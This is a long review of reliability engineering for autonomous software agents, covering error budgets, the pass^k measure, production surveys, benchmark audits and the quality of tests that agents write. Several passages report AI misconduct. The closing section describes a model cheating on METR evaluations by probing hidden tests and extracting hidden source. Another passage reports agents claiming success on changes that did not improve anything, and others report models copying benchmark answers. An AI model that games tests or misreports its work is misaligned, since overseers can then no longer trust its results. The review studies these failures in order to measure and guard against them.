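# Reliability engineering for autonomous software: which practices are mature and which problems remain open

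## What autonomous software is and how to judge whether a practice is mature

Autonomous software does its work without a person checking each step. The term covers agents, which are language models that run in a loop and choose and carry out actions on live systems through tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. It also covers applications whose code agents write and change without a person reading each line. Reliability engineering, which aims to keep software working as its users expect, is much older than either. Its practices include testing before release, gradual rollout, isolation and recovery after a crash, and the question is which of them still hold when an agent does the work.

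Agents and agent-written applications fail in different ways. An agent's model decides what to do at the moment of action, so each refund or deletion is a new output that may differ from the last. An agent-written application, once running, is a conventional program, and its bugs behave like those in any other program. The differences are that nobody has read the code and that changes arrive faster. Organizations aim for up to four times the productivity with coding assistants, according to *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, and human review cannot grow as fast. The payments company Stripe reports merging more than 1,300 agent-produced code changes a week, a figure cited in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026). People at Stripe still review those changes; without that review, the software would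 be autonomous in the sense used here.

### The loop and the harness

A language model only produces text. Everything an agent does passes through its harness, the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory, limits and checks. The harness runs the model in a loop. At each turn, it sends the model the task, a description of the available tools and a record of earlier steps. The model returns text that names a tool and its arguments, such as a database query. The harness checks the request against any rules its builders wrote, runs it and adds the result to the record. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit.

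This division matters for nearly every practice that follows. The model can break a rule that exists only in its instructions, but no text it produces can override a rule enforced by the harness or by the system behind the tool.

Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a long review of the field, that engineers commonly evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems. Hsu and colleagues instead assess the whole deployment, which includes the model and its version, the harness, the tools, the credentials and the operating environment. They treat a product with read-only access in a test environment as a different risk from the same product with production credentials. A new model version or one extra tool can invalidate an earlier assessment.

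### Targets, budgets and oracles

Google began site reliability engineering (SRE) more than two decades ago to manage the scale of its own systems, and much of the vocabulary of reliability engineering comes from SRE. SRE does not aim for perfect reliability, because past a certain level, extra reliability slows development and costs more without users noticing the improvement. Instead, a team sets a service level objective (SLO), a numerical target for how often a service must behave correctly over a stated period. The error budget is the amount of failure that the SLO allows before new releases must slow or stop.

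A target of 99.9% over 30 days allows 43.2 minutes of failure, which is 0.1% of 43,200 minutes. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016) gives the same figure. A single half-hour outage uses 69% of that allowance.

A release rule enforces the error budget. Google's *Embracing Risk* describes a practice in which product managers set the SLO, a neutral monitoring system measures the service, and releases go out only while budget remains. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* halts changes and releases, with exceptions, when a service has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks. Google acknowledges that this approach depends on the reliability team having the authority to stop a launch.

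Counting minutes of downtime suits a service that is either up or down. Google mostly counts requests instead, because some part of a global service is nearly always up. With a 99.99% target, a service that handles 2.5 million requests a day may fail 250 of them. Counting also suits agents, because an agent can stay up all month and make bad decisions throughout. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) extends the error budget from availability to the quality of decisions and proposes widening or narrowing an agent's autonomy according to how much budget remains. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) likewise treats autonomy as a privilege limited by budgets for money, risk and human attention. Its decision rule picks the plan with the highest expected value after subtracting weighted amounts for compute costs, expected losses from failure and reviewers' time. Each organization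 sets its own weights.

An invented online shop will serve for the calculations. One agent handles its 2,000 refund requests a day. Twenty coding agents maintain its code.

A 99.9% target allows the refund agent 60 wrong decisions in its 60,000 monthly requests. An agent that errs on 1% of requests makes 20 wrong decisions a day and uses up the month's budget in three days. Someone has to check decisions to count the errors, because a refund to a customer who was owed nothing is still a valid transaction, whereas a web server that fails usually returns an error code. Suppose a clerk picks 100 decisions a day at random and rechecks them flawlessly. The clerk will find about three errors a month if the agent is exactly on target, and about six if it errs at double the permitted rate. But even when the agent is on target, chance alone will produce six or more in roughly one month out of twelve,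 so it is hard to check a budget this small by sampling.

The test oracle is whatever decides that a given refund was wrong. It can be an assertion in code, a reference answer, a grading model or a person. An oracle checks only the behaviour it observes, which can be less than it seems. For example, Jarmak notes that a test runner may exit with a success code after finding no tests at all. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of one personal-assistant agent system in daily use, describes a subtler case. A function looked for a file in three places, and in production the file was in none of them. Its tests passed because whoever wrote them had laid out the test files according to the same wrong assumption, and the component ran in an unfiltered fallback mode for five days.

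Blast radius is everything that one mistake can reach before a new authorization is needed. If the refund agent's credential can also edit the orders table, damage to that table from a botched query is part of the blast radius of handling refunds, even if it seemed unlikely when someone issued the credential. In one database deletion that Jarmak discusses, the blast radius included both the live data and the material needed to recover it. A warning in the prompt would not have reduced that blast radius.

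### What changes when an agent does the work

Conventional automation follows a fixed path, so a reviewer who certifies the program has certified its behaviour. Telukunta and colleagues argue that certifying the software is not enough for an agent, because its behaviour is probabilistic, draws on an open set of actions, and shifts with context and memory. Amazon Web Services' *Reliability* guidance similarly warns that an agent that works perfectly in testing may become unpredictable in production when its context fills up or a model returns something unexpected.

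Jarmak's measurements of her own tool show how much a single run can mislead. One agent configuration scored 0.054 higher than another on a family of tasks, and 0.300 higher on one of those tasks. When she ran the family three more times with each configuration, the overall lead shrank to 0.0035 (95% confidence interval -0.0005 to 0.0074), and the difference on that one task disappeared. One unusually low score had produced the whole effect. The experiment covers only five tasks on one system, so it doesn't show how common such flukes are, but it is a good reason to distrust any comparison based on single runs.

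A run can also fail silently, reporting success while its result is wrong. Operators of large systems already knew a similar problem, gray failure, in which a component degrades but still passes its health checks. Language models make silent failure worse because they can turn an error into fluent, false prose, which Wu calls "fail-plausible" behaviour. In one incident Wu describes, a logging bug saved a web error page into a cache. A model that read the cache for news then wrote an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the system delivered it to the user as a routine digest.

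Wu collected 22 incidents over eight weeks, using a somewhat wider definition of silence that includes any error signal that never reached a person in usable form. The incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated governance checks kept passing through most of them, and people looking at the output caught about 70%. That share needs careful interpretation because Wu deliberately excluded failures that were not silent, and the sample cannot include failures that nobody has noticed yet. The system's owner and the AI model that helped build it classified the incidents, without independent annotators. The study describes mechanisms in unusual detail, but it is only one case from which to estimate how often tests miss failures in agent systems generally.

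Agents also report completion falsely, and a harness that accepts the report can do harm. Jarmak describes an experiment by Park and Choi that kept an agent and its tools fixed and varied only what the evaluator could see. The agent reported success in all 54 cycles of attempted improvement, but 56% of the measured changes were zero or negative. A gate that relied on the agent's own verdict let all 54 through and caused a 19% decline from the best state reached. The gap between verdict and result disappeared on a task where the evaluator could check success from the finished artifact. The engineering problem here is that an agent's report is poor evidence that its work is done, which is separate from how often agents fail (the best score on *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of running a live service under continuous faults, is 41.3 out of 100).

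Finally, an agent holds credentials and works fast. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that an agent's failure can spread further and faster than a human operator's, and that a single errant prompt to an agent with a developer's standing permissions could bring down global serving infrastructure. Their remedy is to give agents separate identities with access on demand, and to build infrastructure tools that cannot take down production, whoever or whatever calls them. The white paper is Google's account of its own design, so it is better evidence of what the company considers dangerous than of how well the remedy works.

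### The yardstick

Engineers commonly call testing, canary releases (showing a new version to a small share of traffic first), budget enforcement, sandboxing and kill switches mature. They more often describe coordinating agents, observing a whole fleet and self-healing as partly solved. These labels mean little without a criterion for maturity, and published maturity scales do not supply one. Google's levels run from fully manual to fully automatic operation, and the five levels of Telukunta and colleagues grade organizations. An organization can score well on either scale while relying on a practice that does not work.

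The yardstick used here is this reference's own, and it consists of four questions about a practice.

1. Can an engineer state the guarantee exactly, including the conditions under which it holds?
2. Does something that the agent cannot alter enforce it?
3. Can a tester provoke the failure it guards against and measure what happens?
4. Do results from people other than its makers show that it works on agent workloads?

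A practice is mature if the answer to all four questions is yes. It is partly solved if a working mechanism exists but the answer to at least one question is no. It is open if no mechanism offers a guarantee that anyone can state. A practice may be rated differently for ordinary programs and for agents, and the rating for ordinary programs requires outside results only on ordinary workloads.

Suppose the shop's owners want no refund above 200 euros. They can state the limit in the model's prompt, but then nothing outside the model enforces it. If they instead set the limit in the payment service, under an account the agent has no rights to change, the service enforces it, and a tester can check this by requesting 201 euros and seeing whether the service refuses. To count as mature on agent workloads, the practice would still need published results from someone other than the service's vendor.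 The exact wording of a guarantee comes first in judging maturity because a guarantee can be as narrow as this one. It caps each payment but doesn't cover whether the customer was owed a refund, so the agent could issue 2,000 undeserved refunds of 199 euros in a day, costing 398,000 euros, without breaching it.

Parts of the yardstick closely resemble published work. Jarmak asks of any guarantee what the system promises, which component is responsible for the promise, what state survives a failure and what experiment would prove the promise false. Hsu and colleagues ask institutions to make a falsifiable claim about each deployed agent, and they grade the support for it. A claim is asserted if it rests on the institution's own documents and settings without tests, validated if the institution tests its own deployment, and verified if a qualified outsider runs the tests. But these grades apply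 to a particular deployment. An outside assessor could verify one bank's agent without showing that the practices behind it would work anywhere else, as the yardstick requires.

Wu's system shows why provoked failure is necessary. For months, 67 of its checks had been executing empty strings, so they could never fail. The owner now breaks the system on purpose to prove that each check fails when it should.

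### Grading the evidence

Answering the question about outside results requires a way to weigh them, and Jarmak's August 2026 review has the most explicit one. It draws on 164 scholarly works, 100 practitioner records, 29 benchmark records and 17 cases from Jarmak's own systems. From these Jarmak built a catalogue of 206 records, of which 193 are practices that passed an admission test and 13 are research leads without enough support. To pass, a practice needed at least one scholarly source, a synthesis by someone else with a traceable scholarly identity, or two practitioner accounts of independent origin, with all posts about the same accident counted as one account.

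Each piece of evidence then falls into one of four groups.

| Group | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Strong | A controlled comparison, a validated benchmark result or a similarly specific measurement of the claim itself, within stated conditions |
| Directional | Support for a mechanism or for the direction of an effect, without its size or the full recommendation |
| Corroborating | Case reports and practitioner accounts, which show that something can happen but not how often |
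| Null or conflicting | A result that failed to show the expected effect, or that limits another claim |

Each grade applies to a claim, not to a paper or journal. Park and Choi's experiment counts as strong, but only within its own testbed. Mehta's analysis of 1,750 coding-agent runs found that one model submitted an answer every time and solved 44% of the tasks. This counts as directional because the analysis covers 50 tasks and has no controlled design. Several directional findings do not add up to a strong one, even if they agree. Jarmak also rechecked twelve entries with high grades and lowered six, mostly because the source had demonstrated a danger but not a fix for it.

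One author assigned all the grades, using careful judgement and automated tools to search for candidates and challenge the labels. No outside graders have repeated the exercise, so it is unknown how often a second careful reader would agree, and such a reader might well change some of the labels. Jarmak has released a blinded sample of 20 practices for anyone who wants to try grading them. The review also did not directly search three large indexes, the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore and Scopus.

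Even so, a few doubtful labels can't explain how much the strength of the evidence differs between parts of the review. In the part about measurement and experiment design, 18 of 32 pieces of evidence are strong. In the part about containment, recovery and failure analysis, only 3 of 30 are, and the chapter on isolating agents has no strong evidence. Among the 52 practices that Jarmak ranked by consequence, urgency had almost no correlation with having any strong evidence (-0.004). The top-ranked practice, limiting an agent's blast radius, was supported by two practitioner reports.

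Jarmak recommends it anyway, and the reasoning is sound. An engineer can attempt a forbidden write against a test resource and see whether the system refuses, without waiting for a study of how often agents delete databases. Such a control may still rate as only partly solved by the yardstick, because a local check by its owner is not an independent result. That rating would reflect the lack of a study, which is no reason to leave the production database within the agent's reach.

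## How reliable agents are today and how deployed systems compensate

The usual benchmark score is a poor guide to how often agents fail, because it often comes from one run of each task, and an agent that succeeds once may fail when it tries the same task again. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports results for Agent S3, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5 and operates a computer much as a person would. In ten attempts at each task, the agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on only about 36%.

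### One success and an unbroken run

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. At 90% per try, at least one of eight tries almost always succeeds, but all eight succeed only 43% of the time.

Pass@k suits work in which a failed try does little harm and a reliable test can identify a successful one, such as writing code patches that are checked against a trustworthy test suite. Pass^k is the right measure for the shop's refund agent, because eight customers with the same claim should all get the right answer. The agent gets one try per customer, and no one can choose the best of several attempts after the money is sent.

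The same multiplication applies to the steps within a task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 50 steps without an error 61% of the time, and 500 steps only 0.7% of the time. It would need to get each step right 99.98% of the time to complete 500 steps without an error in nine runs out of ten.

These calculations assume that every try or step has the same chance of success and that outcomes are independent. Agent S3's results don't fit the first assumption. About 36% of tasks succeeded on all ten tries, which would require a p of about 90% if p were the same for every task. At that rate, practically every task would succeed at least once in ten tries, but 22% never did. The remaining 42% succeeded on some tries and failed on others. The tasks must therefore differ in difficulty.

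When tasks vary in difficulty, raising the average success rate to the power k understates pass^k. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 90%, and 0.9^8 is 43%, but its expected pass^8 is 58%.

An agent's steps are not always independent. An agent can recover from an error that the formula counts as fatal, for example by noticing that a command failed and trying another. An agent that misreads the refund policy at the first step will go wrong at every later step that relies on the policy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that different agents often share training data and fail in correlated ways, so a second agent may repeat the first one's mistake. The formulas show roughly how fast small failure rates compound, but they do not predict how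 often a particular agent will fail.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue that this definition does not yet transfer to agents because requests are open-ended, the surrounding software and data keep changing, and failure is ambiguous, since an agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule. They instead take four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries and measure them with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

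| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a metric |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Accuracy under the disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
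| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for success or 0 for failure |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times the average severity of those violations |

The consistency formula rewards repeatability whether or not the agent succeeds. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. Two agents with 80% accuracy can therefore have very different consistency scores. An agent that always succeeds on the same 80% of its tasks scores 1, and its owner can learn which tasks to give to someone else. An agent that succeeds in four out of five runs on every task scores 0.36, and its owner can't avoid the failures by reassigning particular tasks.

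Because of a mistake in the formula, an earlier preprint gave a consistency score of 0 to every task with mixed results, so its consistency scores are not comparable with the final ones. The correction is described in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online record of results.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an average can hide rare but severe failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or keep memories. Governability means whether people can audit and constrain a system's decisions over time. Recoverability fills a gap in Rabanser and colleagues' list, since none of their twelve metrics tests whether operators can undo what an agent has done.

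### Whether reliability has risen with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and cancellations. The team used only 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

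The protocol called for five identical runs of each task, plus runs with five paraphrases of the instructions. In other runs, the team injected faults with 20% probability or changed the tools' format. The agents rated their own confidence after finishing, and a language model judged whether they had broken any rules.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled the injected faults well, but several lost accuracy when only the wording of a request changed.

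Models' stated confidence moved closer to their actual success rate on average, but on τ-bench most models' confidence gave almost no indication of which tasks they had got wrong. If a shop used such a model to handle refunds and sent the least confident ones to a clerk, the clerk would catch hardly any more mistakes than by checking the same number at random.

Results for two successive OpenAI models show the size of the gap. The τ-bench figures below come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The GAIA figures come from Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 and *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

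| Measure | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 | 0.60 |
| Consistency, all metrics | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Predictability | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

On τ-bench, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points while outcome consistency rose by 0.03. Nearly two-thirds of the gain in overall reliability came from predictability, and some of that may simply reflect higher accuracy. If an agent always claims 90% confidence, raising its accuracy from 60% to 80% would raise its predictability score from 0.67 to 0.83, even though its confidence still wouldn't distinguish its successes from its failures. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but the predictability score isn't fully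 independent of it. GPT-5.5 also got better at separating its successes from its failures, however, so accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

The GAIA result is worse, with an outcome consistency of 0.60. At least 40% of the tasks must have had mixed results, because each of n tasks can lower the average by at most 1/n.

Reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy because the owner of an agent that fails one task in five needs to know whether it fails on the same tasks each time. One objection is that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, since an agent that never fails is consistent by definition.

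The study is limited to two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and its safety scores depend on a model's judgement. The team used the models' least random setting where possible, which may make agents seem more consistent than they are in ordinary use. Before the final version, the team found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file in an accessible directory and from public websites, and it blocked both. The tracker has no results for models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8.

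In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (October 2026), agents repeated 50 tasks under the same conditions. The share of tasks whose score changed ranged from 18% for an agent using GPT-Sol to 46% for one using Sonnet. Gains and losses largely cancelled out, so the average score hardly moved. In a separate campaign with the same Sonnet configuration, scores changed on only 25.3% of the 87 tasks from which the 50 were drawn. A ranking of agents by consistency should therefore rest on more than one campaign.

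At GPT-5.5's failure rate on τ-bench, the shop's agent would mishandle 410 of its 2,000 daily requests, while a 99.9% target allows two. Routine refunds are probably easier than benchmark tasks, and 26 simulated tasks are a small sample. But even at a tenth of that failure rate, the agent would mishandle 41 requests a day, about 20 times its error budget.

GPT-5.5 has a safety score of 0.96 on τ-bench, but the judge model found a violation in 6.4% of cases, which would be 128 requests a day at the shop. The average severity was 0.6, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all the models. Hsu and colleagues recommend keeping such metrics separate and setting a minimum for each before the runs begin, so that repeated trials can serve as a release gate.

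### How deployed systems compensate

Organizations deploy agents anyway. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined how they do it, drawing on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. The main analysis uses the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Respondents most often named core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top development priority (38%). The interviewed teams dealt with unreliability mainly by restricting what their agents could do.

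Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agents run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also set the sequence of work in advance. One team's insurance software agent, for example, always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks, with discretion only within each stage. Some teams used read-only modes or wrapper interfaces. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with rigorous automated checks.

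The compounding formula helps explain the short runs. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent completes ten steps without an error 90% of the time, and 50 steps 61% of the time. Stopping every ten steps gives a person a chance to catch an error before the next stretch builds on it. It does not make the agent more accurate, and five such stretches will still contain at least one error 39% of the time.

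People also do much of the checking. Among the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on human review and 52% used a language model as a judge. Pan and colleagues describe human evaluation as the primary method, but respondents could select several methods, so the 74% is the share that used it at all. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no formal benchmark and relied on comparisons between versions, user feedback and monitoring in production.

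Benchmarks are hard to build for much of this work. Two teams spent months collecting and labelling data, and one had to customize its product so heavily for each client that a standard test set made no sense. Feedback can also come late. A mistake by the insurance agent may show up only as a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval. Coding agents are an exception, because compilers and test suites give quick feedback.

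All these percentages come from a small, non-random sample. Even in a random sample, 68% of 60 answers would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, and 74% of 31 about 15. The researchers recruited through their professional networks and events linked to the University of California, Berkeley, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The main analysis leaves out agents that never reached a pilot. Pan and colleagues caution against treating the figures as fixed estimates of prevalence. Data collection ended in November 2025, so the ten-step figure may not describe current practice.

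The study also did not measure how often these systems fail or compare restricted agents with freer ones. The evidence that restrictions made the systems reliable enough to deploy comes from the teams themselves, though their account is plausible because shorter runs give an agent fewer chances to fail. If they are right, much of the reliability reported so far comes from the combination of the agent, its restrictions and its reviewers.

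This affects how widely evidence from deployed systems applies. If the shop's agent only drafts refunds and a clerk approves each one, the agent could be wrong one time in five and still save the clerk work. Without the clerk, the same error rate would produce 400 wrong decisions a day, and the earlier success would not show that the remaining safeguards could catch them. Likewise, a rollback procedure that worked for agents supervised every ten steps has not yet been shown to work for one that runs unattended overnight. Answering the yardstick's fourth question for such an agent requires results from runs of similar length with similarly little supervision.

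## Automated testing

Automated tests can check the code that agents write or what the agents do. Running a test once usually shows whether a program passes, but the refund agent's decisions can vary from run to run, so tests can only estimate how often it decides correctly.

Both kinds of test need a way to run the software under chosen conditions and a test oracle to decide whether the outcome was right. Engineers have become very good at running the software, but building the oracle is much harder, and most of the problems described below come from that difficulty.

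### A change on its way to release

Suppose a coding agent adds partial refunds to the shop's payment code. A customer buys three 50-euro items at a 20% discount, pays 120 euros, and returns one item. The shop owes 40 euros, but the new code refunds the list price of 50.

The build turns the source code into a runnable program, and it fails if a file is missing or the parts don't fit together. Static analysis then checks the code, without running it, for known bad patterns such as a password left in the source. Neither stage will detect this bug, because nothing about the code's form shows that 50 euros is the wrong amount.

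Unit tests run one function on chosen inputs and compare its output with an expected value. Integration tests run several parts together, such as the payment code and a database. Either kind would catch the bug if the expected value were 40 euros. But if the coding agent misread the refund policy and also wrote the tests, the expected value will be 50 euros and the tests will pass.

In property-based testing, an engineer states a rule that must always hold instead of the expected answer for each case. A tool then generates many random cases and checks whether any break the rule. For example, the rule might be that the refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid. The tool will soon generate a case in which a customer returns all three items from a 120-euro order and the software refunds 150 euros. This rule would not catch a bug that makes refunds too small.

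Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults. A tool plants small faults, called mutants, in the code, for example by changing a return limit from "30 days or fewer" to "fewer than 30 days", and runs the tests on each altered version. If a test fails, it has killed the mutant. A surviving mutant points to behaviour that no test checks, in this case a return on day 30. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Mutation testing can't expose a requirement that the code omits entirely, because there is no code to alter.

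If the change also gives the refund agent a new tool or prompt, the pipeline has to run the agent as well. The harness runs it on many requests, each with a simulated customer and a copy of the order database, and a grader scores each run. The simplest grader checks the final state, such as whether the right account received 40 euros and nothing else changed.

An agent can reach the correct final state despite making a bad decision. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that many agent failures are visible only in the trace, the ordered record of a run. For example, a refund agent may pay 40 euros without checking that the parcel arrived, and the refund may be correct only by luck. A test of the trace can require the agent to look up the return before it pays. The test must also allow harmless differences between traces, since an agent may reach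 the same result in several acceptable ways.

An automated evaluation can pass a wrong answer if it checks too little. In a case from the consultancy Thoughtworks, an insurance analyst asked an agent for hospital readmission rates among heart-failure patients on one type of Medicare plan. The agent's query included people on another type of plan, used an outdated list of diagnosis codes and started the period a year early. The automated evaluation missed all three mistakes because the query ran and the answer looked reasonable, but a human reviewer caught them. Thoughtworks recommends testing each stage separately, for example by checking that the query filters for the plan named in the question.

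The last stage is the release decision. Conventional tests must normally all pass, while the agent must reach a success rate its owners set in advance. A qualifying version can then go on to a comparison on live traffic.

### Running the tests

The best-known fault in test pipelines themselves is flakiness, in which a test passes on one run and fails on another although the code has not changed. In *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, Ge and Zhang (2026) studied almost 4.9 million automated builds from 1,960 open-source Java projects. Of these builds, 3.2% ran more than once. About two-thirds of those reran only because a maintainer first had to approve a newcomer's change. Of the 52,610 builds that remained, 67.73% were flaky, meaning that at least one job both failed and succeeded on the same code.

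Ge and Zhang found flaky failures in 0.73% of all builds. Flaky tests caused about 65% of these failures, and network trouble another 16%. The true rate is probably higher, because developers have little reason to rerun a build that passes, and some flaky failures recur through many reruns. When Ge and Zhang inspected 50 jobs that had failed ten automated reruns in a row, they found that four were flaky. The builds date from September 2023 to August 2024, so the rate may differ where agents write most of the code.

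Developers usually respond to an intermittent test failure by running the build again. This works when the cause is a dropped network connection, but it can let real bugs through. If the pipeline accepts one success in three tries, a new bug that makes a test fail half the time has an 87.5% chance of getting through. A coding agent told to get the build passing could retry far more than three times, so the harness should limit and record reruns.

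Engineers can detect flaky tests by rerunning them, and can often trace the flakiness to a cause. A wrong expected answer is harder to find because the test produces the same result every time.

### Knowing the right answer

The best evidence that correct oracles are hard to write comes from benchmarks whose tests had already passed expert review. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 coding tasks from real problems in open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code, and hidden tests check whether its repair is correct. Three experts independently reviewed every task before the benchmark's release in 2024.

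OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks, each checked by at least six engineers. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, one task's tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features the description left out.

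The auditors chose tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Still, those flawed tasks alone make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A pipeline of AI agents with a final human check flagged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks, and a separate team of engineers flagged 34.1%.

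In a release gate, a lax test that accepts a wrong answer is usually worse than an overly strict test that rejects a right one, because it lets a bad change reach customers rather than delaying a good one. The February audit provided little information about lax tests because models tend to pass them, and the auditors looked only at tasks that o3 often failed. In the July audit, the engineers chose lax tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent pipeline did so for 4.1%. This was the largest disagreement between the two reviews, which suggests that agents are less likely than people to notice when a test checks too little.

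These rates don't carry over directly to a company's own tests, because the benchmarks judge any possible repair with tests that developers wrote for one particular repair. A company develops its tests and code together, and someone who finds a mismatched function name can fix it the same day. But few companies have six engineers review each test, and the audits found errors even after careful review.

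### Tests that agents write

Agents now write many of the tests themselves. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) found that agents made 16.4% of the test-adding commits it examined, and that their tests raised code coverage about as much as human-written tests did. But coverage only measures which lines of code a test runs, so a test can run every line of a refund function and still pass when the refund amount is wrong.

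*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested six agents on writing complete test suites for 165 applications from written specifications alone. The researchers made an average of 74 mutants of each application, each breaking one requirement. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, wrote tests that detected 55.5% of the mutants. Yet 96% of its tests passed on the correct program, and programs it built from the same specifications passed 92% of the reference tests. Thus the agent usually understood what the software should do but often failed to write tests that would detect incorrect behavior.

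Many of the generated suites were too small or left out important combinations of inputs. In one application, a command had to accept several file paths, and the mutant ignored all but the first. One agent's test caught the mutant because it used two paths, but another agent's test missed it because it used only one. The agents' scores did not change when they were given a working copy of the program.

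Studies that compare agents with people give more favourable results. In *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests*, Leith (2026) examined the tests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for a tool it had built from scratch over several weeks. He removed the code change that had accompanied each test and checked whether the test then failed, as it should. Of the agent's tests, 96.6% failed, compared with 97.7% in Django and 95.4% in Pandas, two widely used projects whose tests were written mostly by people. In all three projects, individual tests detected only about half of the mutants (deliberately introduced faults) in the code that their commits had changed. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), the mutation score, or share of mutants detected, was 0.752 for Claude, 0.546 for Codex and 0.566 for people.

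These findings are consistent. Egashira and colleagues kept only mutants that the reference tests could kill, so the agents were compared with a perfect score by design, and the benchmark has no human baseline. Leith also warns that a mutation score has no established absolute meaning, although a higher score generally indicates a better suite. Agents' tests seem to be about as good as people's, and both miss many faults. Missed faults matter more for autonomous software because a developer who writes a weak test has at least read the code and might have noticed faults that the test misses. If no person reads the code, the suite has to catch those faults too.

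### When the agent games the test

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work. In June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on the same harness (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

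The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though all three come from the same runs. Undetected cheating would also distort the lowest estimate, since METR can only mark down attempts in which it detects cheating.

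Answers can also leak in less deliberate ways. In the February audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter from Django's release notes that the hidden tests required, although the task description did not explicitly require it. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI's second audit because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

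### Keeping the answers out of reach

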